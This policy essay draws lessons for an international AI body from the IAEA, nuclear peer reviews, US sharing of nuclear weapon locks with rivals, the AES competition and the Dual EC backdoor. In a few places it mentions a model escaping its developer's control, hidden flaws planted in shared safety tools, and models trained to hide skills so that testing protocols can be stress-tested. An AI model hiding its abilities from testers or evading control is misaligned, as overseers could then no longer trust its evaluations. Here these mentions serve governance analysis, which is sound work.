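Staff first write an outline that explains why a new standard is needed. Committees of national specialists review it, each covering one field, such as reactor safety, radiation protection, waste, transport or emergency response. Once the Commission on Safety Standards, a group of senior national regulators and officials, approves the outline, experts write a draft. The agency then sends the draft to member states, which usually have about four months to comment. The committees review the revised text and pass it to the Commission for endorsement.

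The Board must approve fundamentals and requirements, while the Director General can issue a guide once the Commission has endorsed it. The technical arm therefore has the most discretion over the documents that commit states the least. Findlay finds that even voluntary standards can influence behaviour, but warns that they tend to be set at the lowest level everyone can agree on.

The agency's safety standards bind its own operations and those that use materials, services or equipment it supplies. Other states can ask the agency to apply them. For projects that it assists, the Statute lets the agency examine reactor designs, require safety measures, send inspectors to check them, and withdraw its help if the recipient does not comply. These powers cover little today because the agency never became the world's supplier of nuclear fuel, the role its founders had planned for it. The United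 States and the Soviet Union supplied other countries directly, and most power stations were built without the agency's materials.

An AI body could have similar influence if it owned something developers needed, such as computing power or the secret questions for the biological-weapon test. It could then require developers to follow safety rules in order to get access. If developers could get the same thing elsewhere, the body would probably lose that influence, as the IAEA did.

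### Missions to power stations and regulators

A government that wants a power station reviewed can ask for an Operational Safety Review Team (OSART). The agency assembles about a dozen specialists, many of them from plants in other countries, who spend two to three weeks on site. They watch operators at work, read records, interview staff and compare what they find with the IAEA's standards. Their report distinguishes recommendations, made where the plant falls short of a standard, from suggestions for doing better. A smaller team usually returns about eighteen months later to see what has changed. The agency has run more than 200 missions since the programme began in 1982.

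The Integrated Regulatory Review Service does the same for national regulators and has carried out more than 100 missions since 2006. Its reviewers, who mostly work for regulators in other countries, check whether the host regulator has enough legal authority, staff and independence. They also examine how it licenses and inspects plants, but they do not certify the plants.

Missions can find a problem without getting anyone to fix it. A team that visited Japan in 2007 recommended that the government clarify how its two nuclear safety bodies divided their work. Japan replaced its regulator only in 2012, after the accident at Fukushima. Findlay plausibly credits missions with improving states' performance over the years. But states that invite missions are probably keener to improve than others, so their progress is weak evidence of what a mission would achieve in a reluctant state.

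The agency occasionally tests competence directly. As part of its review of the treated water from Fukushima, it ran proficiency tests for the Japanese services that measure workers' radiation exposure, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear and Radiation Safety* (2025). The organiser of such a test usually gives laboratories a sample whose true value it knows. An accreditor could similarly give AI laboratories a model with a known score.

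### The Convention on Nuclear Safety

The Convention on Nuclear Safety, in force since 1996, is a binding treaty that covers land-based civil nuclear power plants. Its enforcement is mild. Every three years, each party must report on how it meets its obligations and let the other parties question it, as the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *ONR delegation attends Vienna Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026) explains.

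The latest review ended in Vienna in April 2026. The parties had exchanged reports and written questions in the months before. At the meeting they split into seven groups, each with a mix of countries that had large nuclear programmes, small ones or none. Most parties presented a report to their group, and most of those that did took further questions. The group then agreed a review report by consensus, which gives the country under review a way to resist harsh wording.

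The Convention on Nuclear Safety's *Summary Report* (2026) records 5,481 written questions from the parties, or about 64 for each of the 85 national reports filed. All but 79 were answered. But 13 of the 98 parties submitted no report, 11 submitted theirs late and 11 did not attend the review meeting. None of the 13 has a nuclear power station, so most of the missing reports matter little for reactor safety. Bangladesh is a more worrying case because it is building its first plant and was one of three countries that answered none of the written questions they received.

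The groups identified 164 challenges, 57 suggestions and 207 areas of good performance. ENSI (2026), the Swiss nuclear regulator, reported that Switzerland received four areas of good performance and one challenge, the long-term availability of technical expertise. Parties noticed that different groups still judged by different standards, despite checklists meant to ensure consistency. By the time of the meeting, only 12 parties had put their reports on the IAEA's public website. The rest were due within 90 days unless the country concerned objected.

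Peer review also depends on states controlling their own plants. Russia has occupied Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia power station since 2022, and the UK government's *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026) says Russia's presence stops the Ukrainian authorities from regulating the plant effectively. The treaty gives the meeting no means of restoring Ukrainian control.

### The operators' own reviews

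After the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, nuclear operators from both sides of the Cold War founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow in 1989. Its members are companies and state enterprises that run nuclear power stations. Teams of engineers from other operators visit a plant for about two weeks, watch its staff at work, and give its managers a confidential report.

Because WANO reviews are confidential, a plant manager can admit a near miss without alerting the press or a regulator, and a visiting engineer can be blunt. The reviewers also have recent experience running reactors, so they pass on tacit knowledge as they inspect. The reviews are therefore a strong way to transfer knowledge, but outsiders cannot tell whether a plant did well or acted on the advice, so a review is a poor substitute for a public certificate.

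The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an American organisation, developed this approach after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. Its reviews carry more weight because it shares its ratings with other companies' chief executives and with the industry's insurer, so a bad rating can embarrass a company and cost it money. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees argued that American operators policed one another because an accident at any plant would endanger the whole industry. AI developers have a similar reason to worry about their weakest competitor. INPO also helped the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission prepare *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026) for review under the Convention.

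### What changed after Fukushima

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut the power to the Fukushima Daiichi station in Japan, and three reactors melted down. That June, Yukiya Amano, then the IAEA's Director General, proposed that the agency choose plants at random and review one reactor in ten over three years. With about 440 reactors in the world, that would have meant around fifteen reviews a year, whereas the agency's OSART missions have averaged about five.

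Governments kept the reviews voluntary. Their September 2011 action plan encouraged states to invite missions, including at least one to a power station within three years. Germany was among the governments that had wanted more, but countries with large nuclear industries were unwilling to give the agency a right of entry.

Switzerland proposed an amendment to the Convention that would have required new plants to meet stricter design goals and operators to improve existing plants in line with them. The parties could not agree on it at a diplomatic conference in 2015 and instead adopted the Vienna Declaration, which states similar goals as non-binding principles. At their 2026 meeting they recalled their commitment to the Declaration. According to the meeting's summary report, the states' own national reports confirmed that they were still following it.

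Compulsory reviews did spread outside the IAEA. The European Union amended its nuclear safety law in 2014 to require member states to examine a common safety topic at least every six years and have peers from other countries review the results. WANO shortened the usual interval between plant reviews from six years to four, added emergency planning to their scope, and required new plants to be reviewed before start-up. The EU already had common institutions to enforce its rules, and WANO's members could accept tougher reviews partly because the results stayed private.

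### Technical cooperation and the spread of weapons

The IAEA's technical cooperation programme passes nuclear skills to states that lack them. Governments pay for it mainly through voluntary contributions to a fund, for which the agency sets an annual target. By the end of October 2025 they had paid in €70.6 million, or 72.1% of that year's target. The programme for 2026 and 2027 proposed 452 projects.

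Recipient governments propose the projects, the agency's staff assess them and the Board approves them. The Statute requires the Board to consider whether a project is feasible, whether its safety arrangements are adequate, and whether the state could obtain the money and equipment elsewhere. A recipient must accept safeguards on the project and promise not to use the help for military purposes. It must also give the agency the scientific information it develops as a result of the help. Members decide what other information to share.

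Much of the agency's help has little to do with power stations. It teaches doctors radiotherapy and teaches agricultural scientists to control pests by releasing sterile insects. It pays for fellowships, sends experts and equipment, and runs courses. Some of the help concerns safety directly. According to the IAEA, between July 2024 and June 2025 it commented on the nuclear legislation of 13 states and trained new radiation regulators in Accra. The Accra course ran from May to July 2024, which gives some idea of how long it takes to teach this work in person.

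The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann argued in *Spreading Temptation* (2009) that peaceful nuclear assistance spreads nuclear weapons. He analysed more than 2,000 bilateral civil nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. States that received such help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. He argued that civil help trains scientists and lowers the cost of a weapons programme, which makes starting one more attractive when a threat appears. His clearest case is India, which made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

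Several critics replied in *International Security* in 2010. One of them, Matthew Kroenig, has argued that the danger lies mainly in sensitive assistance, such as help with making weapons-grade material, rather than in civil cooperation generally. Cause and effect may also run the other way, because a government that already wants a bomb has good reason to ask for civil help first. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), Nicholas Miller found that states with nuclear energy programmes had not been significantly more likely to seek or acquire weapons. He argued that such programmes make secret weapons work easier to detect and leave a state more exposed to sanctions.

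These studies measure different things. Fuhrmann counted agreements between pairs of states, and Miller looked at energy programmes, which many recipients of civil help never built. *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), by Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow, comes closest to the IAEA's own work because it examines the agency's technical cooperation. It found that states which received help related to the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to pursue weapons. The fuel cycle includes enrichment and reprocessing, which can yield material for a bomb. This result supports Fuhrmann's warning, but also Kroenig's view that the type of help matters.

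An AI body could apply the same test to each technique before sharing it. It could share the protocol for the biological-weapon test widely, but it should be much more careful with methods for getting the most out of a model, because they can also make models more capable. A promise of peaceful use would offer little protection, because recipients can't return knowledge to the agency as they can nuclear material.

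### Why states accepted one set of inspections and not the other

Safeguards inspections probably became binding while safety standards stayed advisory largely because of who would have been inspected. The United States and the Soviet Union already had nuclear weapons and wanted to stop other countries from getting them. Under safeguards, inspectors went mainly to other countries, but under binding safety reviews they would have gone to American and Soviet reactors too. The two superpowers had other channels for addressing their own worst risks, including quiet exchanges about warhead safety.

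The NPT also promised access to civil nuclear technology to states that accepted safeguards, and suppliers could refuse fuel and reactors to a country that would not admit inspectors. Nobody had comparable leverage over safety, because by the time of Chernobyl the countries with the most reactors could build and fuel them without the agency's help.

Safety is also harder to reduce to a rule. An inspector can weigh plutonium and compare the result with a declaration. But judging whether a reactor could survive a tsunami requires assumptions about geology, engineering and staff competence, so honest experts may disagree.

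Governments can also object to binding reviews on the principle that operators and national regulators should be responsible for safety. An operator might relax after passing an international inspection, and a government could blame the agency if the plant later failed. The Boeing 737 MAX shows this concern is reasonable, since foreign authorities had relied heavily on the FAA's approval. But it doesn't rule out compulsory reviews, because ICAO audits governments without taking over their responsibility for aircraft.

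States may have feared weapons more than accidents. A secret bomb is a deliberate threat to other countries, whereas a reactor accident usually does most harm at home, so the owner already has a strong reason to prevent it. Chernobyl weakened this argument by spreading fallout across Europe, but did not change who had the right to inspect.

The United States and China are in a similar position on frontier AI to the one the major nuclear countries held on nuclear safety. Most of the leading developers are based there, so binding inspections would start with their companies, and they need an international body's technical help less than anyone. This evidence suggests that they would accept advisory reviews long before inspections. They might accept inspections sooner if they saw each other's AI as a threat comparable to a secret weapon.

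### Whether the IAEA is a good model for AI

Supporters of an "IAEA for AI" mostly have safeguards in mind. In *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, Wasil (2024) argues that the agency's main strength as an example is verification, because its inspectors can give governments information that they would not trust from one another. He also points to its emergency centre, which shares information and arranges help during a nuclear crisis. An AI body could do the same if a model escaped its developer's control or attackers used one against several countries.

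Proposals to copy the inspections often treat advanced computer chips as the equivalent of uranium. Developers need large numbers of chips to train frontier models, and inspectors could count them and monitor how much computing they do. This could help to show whether a developer was hiding a large training run, but not whether the resulting model helped people to build biological weapons. Inspectors would still need to test the model, and their results would depend on judgement and effort, as reactor reviews do. The IAEA's binding inspections therefore suit limits on how much computing developers use, while its advisory safety standards are closer to sharing and certifying safety techniques.

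AI also spreads more easily than nuclear material. Findlay notes that a state must mine, process and enrich nuclear material and build it into a weapon before it becomes deadly, which gives inspectors many places to look. A thief can copy a model's weights in hours and leave the original in place. An inspector can seal a container of uranium and check months later that nobody has opened it, but a developer may release several new versions of a model in that time.

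The politics may also be harder for AI. Wasil points out that governments agreed on the danger of nuclear weapons after seeing them used in war, while experts still disagree about the most serious risks from AI. He adds that enforcement depends on the great powers. The United States, for example, helped negotiate the agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme but withdrew from it in 2018. Wasil still thinks verification is worth having, because agreements can be useful even if compliance weakens over time.

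These objections apply much more to copying the IAEA in full than to borrowing parts of it. An AI body could begin with invited missions and proficiency tests while states negotiated over inspections, but it would risk never moving past this stage. The IAEA's safety reviews are still voluntary more than forty years after they began, despite two major accidents.

Findlay also recommends some departures from the original. He would not permanently divide states into those that must accept inspection and those that need not, or let one state's refusal hold up the whole system. He would involve companies from the start, because the IAEA kept the nuclear industry at a distance and has only recently begun to correct this. He suggests the International Labour Organization as one model, where employers and trade unions are represented alongside governments. In an AI body, developers would probably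 take the employers' place, but who should take the unions' place is less clear.

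## Nuclear weapons: safety methods passed between rivals without a standing body

At the height of the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about one of its methods for preventing unauthorised nuclear explosions, and in the 1990s it helped Russia with much more advanced ones. It refused similar help to China and Pakistan. Officials and weapons scientists decided what to share country by country, without an international organisation to manage the process. These cases therefore show how much rivals can share without a standing body and what they lose by not having one.

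### Locks and sensors

A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock inside a nuclear weapon. Nobody can arm the weapon without entering a code, so a thief or a rogue officer can't set it off. President Kennedy ordered PALs for American weapons in Europe in 1962.

Early PALs had four-digit codes. A thief who could try one code every ten seconds would get through all 10,000 in about 28 hours. Later versions had longer codes and locked the weapon after a few wrong guesses. With a six-digit code and five tries, the thief's chance of guessing the code falls to 1 in 200,000. Engineers also built later PALs deep into the warhead, so that nobody could wire around them without taking the weapon apart.

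An environmental sensing device blocks detonation unless the weapon has followed a normal flight. For a missile warhead, that might mean the hard acceleration of launch, a period of weightlessness, and sudden slowing as it re-enters the atmosphere. A stolen warhead in a truck goes through none of this. To build the device, engineers must know how the missile flies and connect the sensor to the firing circuit in a way that a thief can't imitate.

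An engineer can explain the idea behind either device in a sentence, but could hardly explain a modern version in full without describing the weapon around it.

### Ding's theory

Ding (2024), in *Keep your enemies safer*, asks why the United States shared its methods with some rivals and not others, although an accident in any of those countries could have harmed it too. His answer depends on how complex the method is:

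1. A state can pass on a simple method as an idea, and the recipient's engineers can work out the rest.
2. A complex method depends on tacit knowledge, so the recipient needs help from people who have built one.
3. A complex method also depends on the secret design of the weapon. An engineer who explains it may give away more than intended, and the recipient may have to reveal its own design to get useful help.
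4. Engineers can avoid this only if they know their counterparts well enough to judge what they already understand and what they would infer from a hint.
5. Engineers build that kind of trust through regular contact. Rivals can therefore share simple methods without much contact, but they will share complex ones only if their weapons scientists have worked together.

Ding tests the theory on four American decisions, using interviews and archives.

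| Recipient | Years | Methods | Contact between weapons scientists | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1961–63 | Basic | Little | Share |
| China | 1990–99 | Complex | Limited | Withhold |
| Pakistan | 1998–2003 | Complex | Very little | Withhold |
| Russia | 1994–2007 | Complex | Extensive | Share |

Sharing the idea with the Soviets required hardly any contact. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described permissive action links (PALs) in a public speech in Michigan. The economist Thomas Schelling later said that a 12-year-old could understand the mechanics within minutes once someone had explained the concept.

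Russia needed far more help, and its scientists already knew the Americans. In 1988 American and Soviet teams had measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, and from 1992 the directors of the weapons laboratories visited one another. The two governments signed an agreement on warhead safety and security in December 1994. Under it, American scientists helped the Russians build an automated system, connected to the warheads, that tracked their location and condition. When an approach would fail, the Americans could say so without describing what they had used instead, and the Russians knew enough to make use of the warning.

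Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and after the September 2001 attacks American officials worried that terrorists might steal one. The United States gave Pakistan equipment for guarding its weapons but not permissive action links (PALs), the coded locks that prevent unauthorized use. Pakistani officials were also wary of American locks, which might contain a hidden way to disable the weapons. A government would have a similar worry about AI safety software offered by a rival.

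Some American policymakers also feared that better locks would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons closer to readiness. Suppose a lock halves the chance of an unauthorised launch for each ready weapon. If the owner then keeps three times as many weapons ready, the total risk rises by half. Sharing an effective safety technique can therefore increase the overall danger.

### Whether the four cases support the theory

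The four cases fit the theory, but they also fit the two explanations it is meant to improve on, which are the political damage from sharing and the risk of helping the recipient build better weapons. Russia in the 1990s was on good terms with Washington, and Congress was already paying to secure Russian weapons. China had crushed the Tiananmen Square protests in 1989, and Pakistan had tested its bombs despite American pressure not to. The risk of helping a weapons programme followed the same order. The United States had carried out 1,054 nuclear tests, the Soviet Union 715, China about 45 and Pakistan, by its own count, six. Chinese designers therefore had much more to learn from an American hint than Russian designers, who had little to learn.

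China also had more contact with American weapons scientists than the theory might suggest. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) describes visits that began in the late 1970s. Siegfried Hecker directed Los Alamos, one of the American weapons laboratories, from 1986 to 1997. Harold Agnew, a former director of the laboratory, toured the tunnels at China's nuclear test site in the early 1980s and brought back a Chinese request for help with PALs. The Department of Energy refused, saying the NPT didn't allow it. Agnew thought the refusal was very short-sighted.

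The legal objection was weaker for China than for Pakistan. The treaty forbids nuclear powers from helping "any non-nuclear-weapon State" make nuclear weapons, and it recognises China, but not Pakistan, as a nuclear power. American secrecy law was a separate obstacle in both cases, but the government had found ways to work with Russia within that law.

A later Chinese request is harder for the theory to explain. Danny Stillman, a Los Alamos specialist who often visited Chinese nuclear sites, said that Chinese scientists asked in the early 1990s for help with older PALs. McNaughton had been able to explain the idea in a speech, so the United States could presumably have helped with an old lock before the engineers had built much trust. The American refusal looks more political than technical. Ding's theory may still hold, because the Chinese already had the published idea and probably wanted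 help fitting it to their own weapons. A senior scientist at Sandia, another American weapons laboratory, thought the Chinese had confused PALs with a different device, which suggests the two sides still lacked a common vocabulary.

Contact also depends on politics. American officials decided which Chinese scientists their laboratories could meet and what they could discuss, so opposition in Washington could have prevented both the contact and the transfer. A better test would need either a hostile pair of states whose engineers knew each other well or a friendly pair whose engineers did not, preferably with a transferring state other than the United States. Russia may have been such a state. By 1994, only about two years after Russian and Chinese weapons institutes resumed contact, Hecker and his colleagues suspected that Russia had helped China with PALs, but nobody has published proof.

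Ding's account of how complex methods pass between engineers is persuasive, particularly because of what happened in Russia. The cases don't show that China would have received the locks if there had been more contact. Contact is probably necessary for sharing a complex method, but a government can still refuse.

### What the laboratories did share with China

Ding's table lists China as a refusal, yet the exchanges between American and Chinese laboratories from 1994 to 1999 largely achieved their goals. These findings are compatible because Ding examines devices built into weapons, while the exchanges dealt mostly with guarding and accounting for nuclear material, controlling exports and checking compliance with the nuclear test ban. None of these required anyone to explain how a warhead works.

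Hecker had wanted a broader programme. After leading a delegation to China's main weapons laboratory in October 1994, he recommended including the safety of the weapons themselves and starting with basic science, which he considered the best way to build trust. The State Department limited the programme to nonproliferation and safeguards, and a group drawn from six American agencies had to ensure that all contacts with the Chinese fitted government policy. The director of the Chinese laboratory could approve scientific visits and collaborations himself unless foreign officials were involved, so the Chinese weapons scientists seem to have had more independence in this programme than the Americans.

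The workshops began in 1996. One taught Chinese specialists how to design physical protection for a storage site, and another covered where to place cameras, alarms and measuring instruments. The two sides also wrote a shared glossary. In June 1998 they spent a week demonstrating a complete protection system at a civilian institute in Beijing. The Americans brought cameras, metal detectors, encrypted locks and a barcode system for the nuclear material. The Chinese provided the building, the fencing and instruments that identify the material without damaging it.

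Recipients also have secrets to protect. A Chinese institute declined one of Sandia's proposals, a joint experiment to improve the detection of nuclear tests from the tremors they cause, because the measurements might have let the Americans work out the size of China's past tests.

According to Hecker, later cooperation significantly improved security at China's civilian nuclear sites. He can't say how much of this reached the military sites, because the laboratories lost direct contact with them. He also helped create the programme, so he is likely to view it favourably. But even by his account, it mainly transferred methods for protecting nuclear material and didn't make China's weapons safer. He thought the oversight process had caused Los Alamos to lose its close ties with the scientists who designed those weapons.

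### How the Cox Report ended the exchanges

In 1998 the US House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox to investigate whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its rockets. That October the committee widened its inquiry to espionage at the nuclear laboratories. In 1995 an informant had provided evidence that China held detailed information about American warheads, including the submarine-launched W-88. The committee's classified report of January 1999 concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American weapons. In March the *New York Times* reported a breach at Los Alamos, and the government dismissed Wen Ho Lee, a scientist there. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage, and he later pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information.

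Some of the alarm was justified. A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah found that China had obtained classified weapons information by spying, and that this had probably sped up parts of its later weapons work. But the panel thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. It also recommended a separate assessment of scientific contacts, including their value for safety. Scholars at Stanford called some of the Cox Report's conclusions unwarranted. The informant's evidence can't have come from the exchange workshops, which started a year after he came forward. It could have come from earlier visits, though nobody has shown that it did.

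Congress and the government ignored the panel's advice on contacts. The exchanges stopped, and China broke off relations with the American weapons laboratories for several years.

Officials tried to restart the cooperation from 2003. General Qian Shaojun, who ran China's nuclear weapons research, asked for a letter saying it had been legal and had benefited both sides. Linton Brooks, who ran the American nuclear weapons agency, could get officials in Washington to agree that it had been legal, but not that it had been beneficial. The letter was never sent. The scandal had also hurt the Chinese scientists, since many people in China now believed their famous bomb designers had succeeded by theft.

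Work continued on less sensitive subjects, mostly with civilian institutes. Before the 2008 Olympics, American laboratories helped improve security at 11 Chinese facilities that held radioactive material. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes a later programme that Stanford ran with Chinese nuclear experts from 2014 to 2020, partly on preventing nuclear terrorism. The two governments also opened a joint training centre for nuclear security near Beijing. Official cooperation on nuclear security has since stopped, but in July 2026 the centre hosted unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026), a non-profit that helped arrange them.

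A standing body might have reduced the damage. It could have kept its own record of what each side had shared, so that accusations of spying could be checked without relying on the accused laboratories' word. Its staff could also have kept up some contact while the governments weren't speaking. But the body would not have removed the political problem, because Congress could have cut its funding or forbidden American scientists to take part. The US nuclear regulator kept working with its Chinese counterpart after 1999 without any new organisation, and a commissioner visited China in 2001. This was possible because civil reactor safety was much less controversial than anything involving weapons laboratories.

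### Which AI techniques rivals could share

American and Chinese AI researchers already know one another fairly well. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) found that since 2017, Americans have written AI safety papers with researchers from China more often than with those from any other foreign country. Most American safety papers still have no foreign co-author. The contact is also mainly academic, and a professor may know little about how a company tests its best model. Los Alamos had the same problem when it hosted Chinese physicists for basic research.

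Bucknall and colleagues compared four areas of possible cooperation: verification mechanisms, protocols, shared infrastructure and evaluations. For each area they asked whether cooperation could advance the most powerful AI generally, help the rival catch up or pull ahead, expose sensitive information, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by planting a hidden flaw. They reasoned through examples and did not measure the risks or compare the benefits, so their ranking is an informed judgement.

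Bucknall and colleagues consider verification mechanisms and protocols easier to share. A verification mechanism confirms a claim a developer has already made, such as how much computing it used to train a model, so it need not reveal anything new about how to build one. Inspectors could still learn about a data centre's equipment and weak points, and a rival could build a way to cheat into the mechanism. They suggest developing such tools in the open and paying people to find flaws. Protocols are even easier to share when they only record what both sides already know, though states may try to shape them to suit their own companies.

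Infrastructure is riskier because software and computing power bought for safety research can also serve other projects. Evaluations can involve secret knowledge about biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Neither area is off limits in their view, and some evaluation software carries little risk.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) is more cautious. RAND, an American research institute, recommends that American experts meet Chinese ones now, so that closer cooperation is possible later. But it thinks discussing incident reporting and risk management would be safer than discussing technical methods. A test of whether a model can carry out cyberattacks could help train a model to do so, and research into how models work internally has occasionally led to more efficient designs. RAND accepts that Chinese researchers would probably discover most of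 these things anyway, but thinks even a few months' lead could matter. It adds that the United States could learn from China, whose AI regulations already require some form of incident reporting.

RAND agrees with Bucknall and colleagues about protocols and disagrees mainly about verification, which is technical work. RAND's caution makes sense for methods that also improve a model, but less so for tools that only check a claim, because the two governments would need to trust those tools before they could rely on any agreement. The PAL history also may not support meetings on governance alone. If Ding is right, engineers learn what they can safely tell one another by working on technical problems together, and officials comparing risk frameworks would not gain that knowledge.

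American and Russian scientists built an early checking tool of this kind, called an "information barrier", and demonstrated it at Los Alamos in 2000. It measured a container of plutonium but displayed only yes or no answers to questions agreed beforehand. For instance, it could confirm that the plutonium was weapons-grade without revealing its exact composition. The two governments never used it to verify an agreement, so it shows only that rivals can design such a system together.

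The parts of the biological-weapon test vary just as much in how hard they are to transfer. The ranking below, from easiest to hardest, is based on Ding's reasoning about tacit knowledge and on the four risks that Bucknall and colleagues identify.

| Part of the test | Main obstacle | Possible way to transfer it |
|---|---|---|
| Written protocol | Agreeing on the wording and the threshold | Publish it |
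| Software that puts the questions and records the answers | Hidden flaws | Publish the code so both sides can inspect it |
| Confirmation that a model scored below the threshold | Trust in the equipment and in the testers' effort | Build a system together that reveals only pass or fail |
| Skill in running the test | Tacit knowledge | Have testers work side by side on a model that anyone can download |
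| Questions and answers | They describe the hard steps in making a weapon | Let each side write its own, or use a neutral custodian |
| The best methods for drawing out a model's abilities | They also make models more useful and more dangerous | Withhold them |

The pass-or-fail system is the most attractive of these for a certifying body, because it would let one state check another's claim without receiving the questions or the model. It would be harder to build than the Russian and American device, because a model's score, unlike the composition of plutonium, depends on the testers' effort. Both sides would have to agree in advance on how many attempts the testers get and which tools they use, and the system would have to confirm that the testers kept to those terms.

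For the methods at the bottom of the table, the Americans' warnings to Russian engineers suggest a compromise. A tester could tell a foreign laboratory that its score for a model looks too low, without explaining how to get a higher one. But the laboratory would still learn that its model has abilities it hasn't found yet.

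## Encryption and computer security: open standards and recognised certificates

Encryption specialists publish their methods, whereas American and Russian weapons scientists shared their warhead safety methods in private. Encryption methods can be public because a good cipher (a method of scrambling data) stays secure even if an attacker knows exactly how it works. Only the key, a number held by the sender and receiver, has to stay secret. A US government agency ran a public competition to choose the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which protects Wi-Fi networks and much of the world's web traffic.

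Buyers can't tell from a published standard whether a particular product follows it, so they rely on laboratories and certifiers. Just over thirty countries accept one another's computer security certificates. This arrangement is probably the closest existing model for states that want to accept one another's AI test results.

### How cryptographers chose AES

In the 1990s the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, needed to replace the Data Encryption Standard (DES). DES keys were 56 bits long, so there were about 72 quadrillion possible keys. In 1998 a specially built machine found the right one in 56 hours. At that speed, a search for a 128-bit key would take around 30 billion billion years.

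NIST also had to win back cryptographers' trust. In 1993 the US government had promoted a secret cipher called SKIPJACK, in a system that let officials with a court order decrypt messages. Five invited experts found no significant weakness in the cipher, but this changed few minds, according to *Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard* (2021) by Miles Smid, who was responsible for developing AES at NIST. A year later an outside researcher found a flaw in the part of the system that gave officials access. Smid concluded that another cipher designed and judged by the government alone would struggle to win acceptance.

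The competition had five stages:

1. **Rules.** In January 1997 NIST published draft requirements and asked for comments. It issued the final call for entries in September, after a public workshop had discussed key sizes and other requirements.
2. **Entries.** NIST received 21 submissions by the June 1998 deadline and accepted the 15 that were complete. The entrants came from twelve countries, according to Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues (2001), in *Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)*.
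3. **First round.** Cryptographers tried to break the published entries, and by March 1999 they had claimed attacks on five of them. At a conference in Rome that month, attendees filled in a form on which entries should go forward. Rijndael, a Belgian entry, got 77 votes for and one against. The five entries with the best results became the finalists.
4. **Second round.** Researchers spent about nine months attacking the finalists and measuring their speed. NIST received 136 sets of comments, and NIST posted more than 800 pages of public analysis online.
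5. **Decision.** NIST chose Rijndael in October 2000 and approved it as a federal standard in December 2001.

Nobody had found a successful attack on any finalist. Three of the others had larger security margins than Rijndael. A cipher scrambles data in repeated rounds, and its margin is how many more rounds it uses than attackers can break. NIST judged Rijndael's margin adequate and preferred it largely because it ran well on everything from smart cards to large computers. It was also among the easiest to protect against attackers who measure a device's power use or timing.

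Nechvatal and colleagues explain that NIST considered scoring the finalists numerically but expected disputes over the weights, so a team of NIST staff chose the winner by judgement. But the evidence behind the choice was public, and the losing teams largely respected the winner, Rijndael. At the last conference, representatives of the other four finalists each named it as the best entry after their own, provided it had more rounds. NIST left the number of rounds unchanged.

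Companies adopted AES widely even though NIST could not force anyone to use it. By 2021 NIST's validation programme had checked more than 5,770 implementations of AES, compared with fewer than 700 of DES over three decades. A NIST-sponsored study estimated the net economic benefit at between $844.5 million and $250 billion, depending on how far the researchers extrapolated from their survey. That range is too wide to be much use, but the benefit was clearly much larger than the cost of the competition.

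NIST was not independent of its government. Before starting the competition, NIST asked the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, whether it objected. NIST also worried that the NSA might report a classified weakness in an entry, which would force NIST to reject the entry without giving a reason. Smid says the two agencies never found a good solution, though the problem did not arise. The NSA chose not to enter a cipher of its own so that nobody could accuse NIST of favouring it.

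The AES competition shows that a state agency can produce a standard that foreigners trust if they can check the evidence themselves. An AI body could run a similar competition for testing methods. Entrants would publish their protocols, and rivals would try to defeat them, for example by training a model to hide a harmless skill. This approach would not work for the secret questions in the biological-weapon test. The competition would also have to move faster than the one for AES, which took almost five years.

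### How ISO makes a standard

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is a non-governmental organisation whose members are national standards bodies, one for each country. Some members are government agencies and others are private associations. ISO writes computing standards jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), so the names of these standards begin with "ISO/IEC".

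National bodies propose new standards and send experts to draft them. The working group revises the text after each round of comments, and the national bodies then vote. At the main ballot, two thirds of the participating countries that vote must approve the text, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast can be negative. Abstentions don't count. Each country has one vote, so the United States has no more formal power than Norway.

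This gives ISO considerable independence from any single government, but less control over its own work. Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, points out that ISO and the IEC cannot set their own agenda, because they act on proposals from their members. Their committees work slowly and typically revise a standard only every five years. Both organisations also sell their standards, so most are behind a paywall. If AI safety methods were published this way, laboratories in poorer countries would have to pay to read the methods they were supposed to follow.

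### The random-number generator

A cipher needs keys that nobody can predict, and computers usually produce them with a random-number generator. One such generator, Dual EC, uses two fixed points on a mathematical curve. Someone who chose the points and knew a secret relationship between them could use a little of the generator's output to predict the rest, including other people's keys.

The NSA promoted Dual EC in several standards committees. ISO published it in 2005, and NIST followed in June 2006. None of the standards documents names its author, and Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG* finds it unclear whether the ISO committee knew where it came from. Cryptographers also had technical reasons to avoid Dual EC, because it was much slower than the alternatives and its output was less random (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, *Dual EC*, 2015).

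In 2007 two Microsoft researchers publicly showed how a backdoor in the generator could work, but the generator stayed in the standards. In September 2013 the press reported that the NSA had tried to weaken encryption standards, citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the agency. NIST withdrew its recommendation of the generator in 2014.

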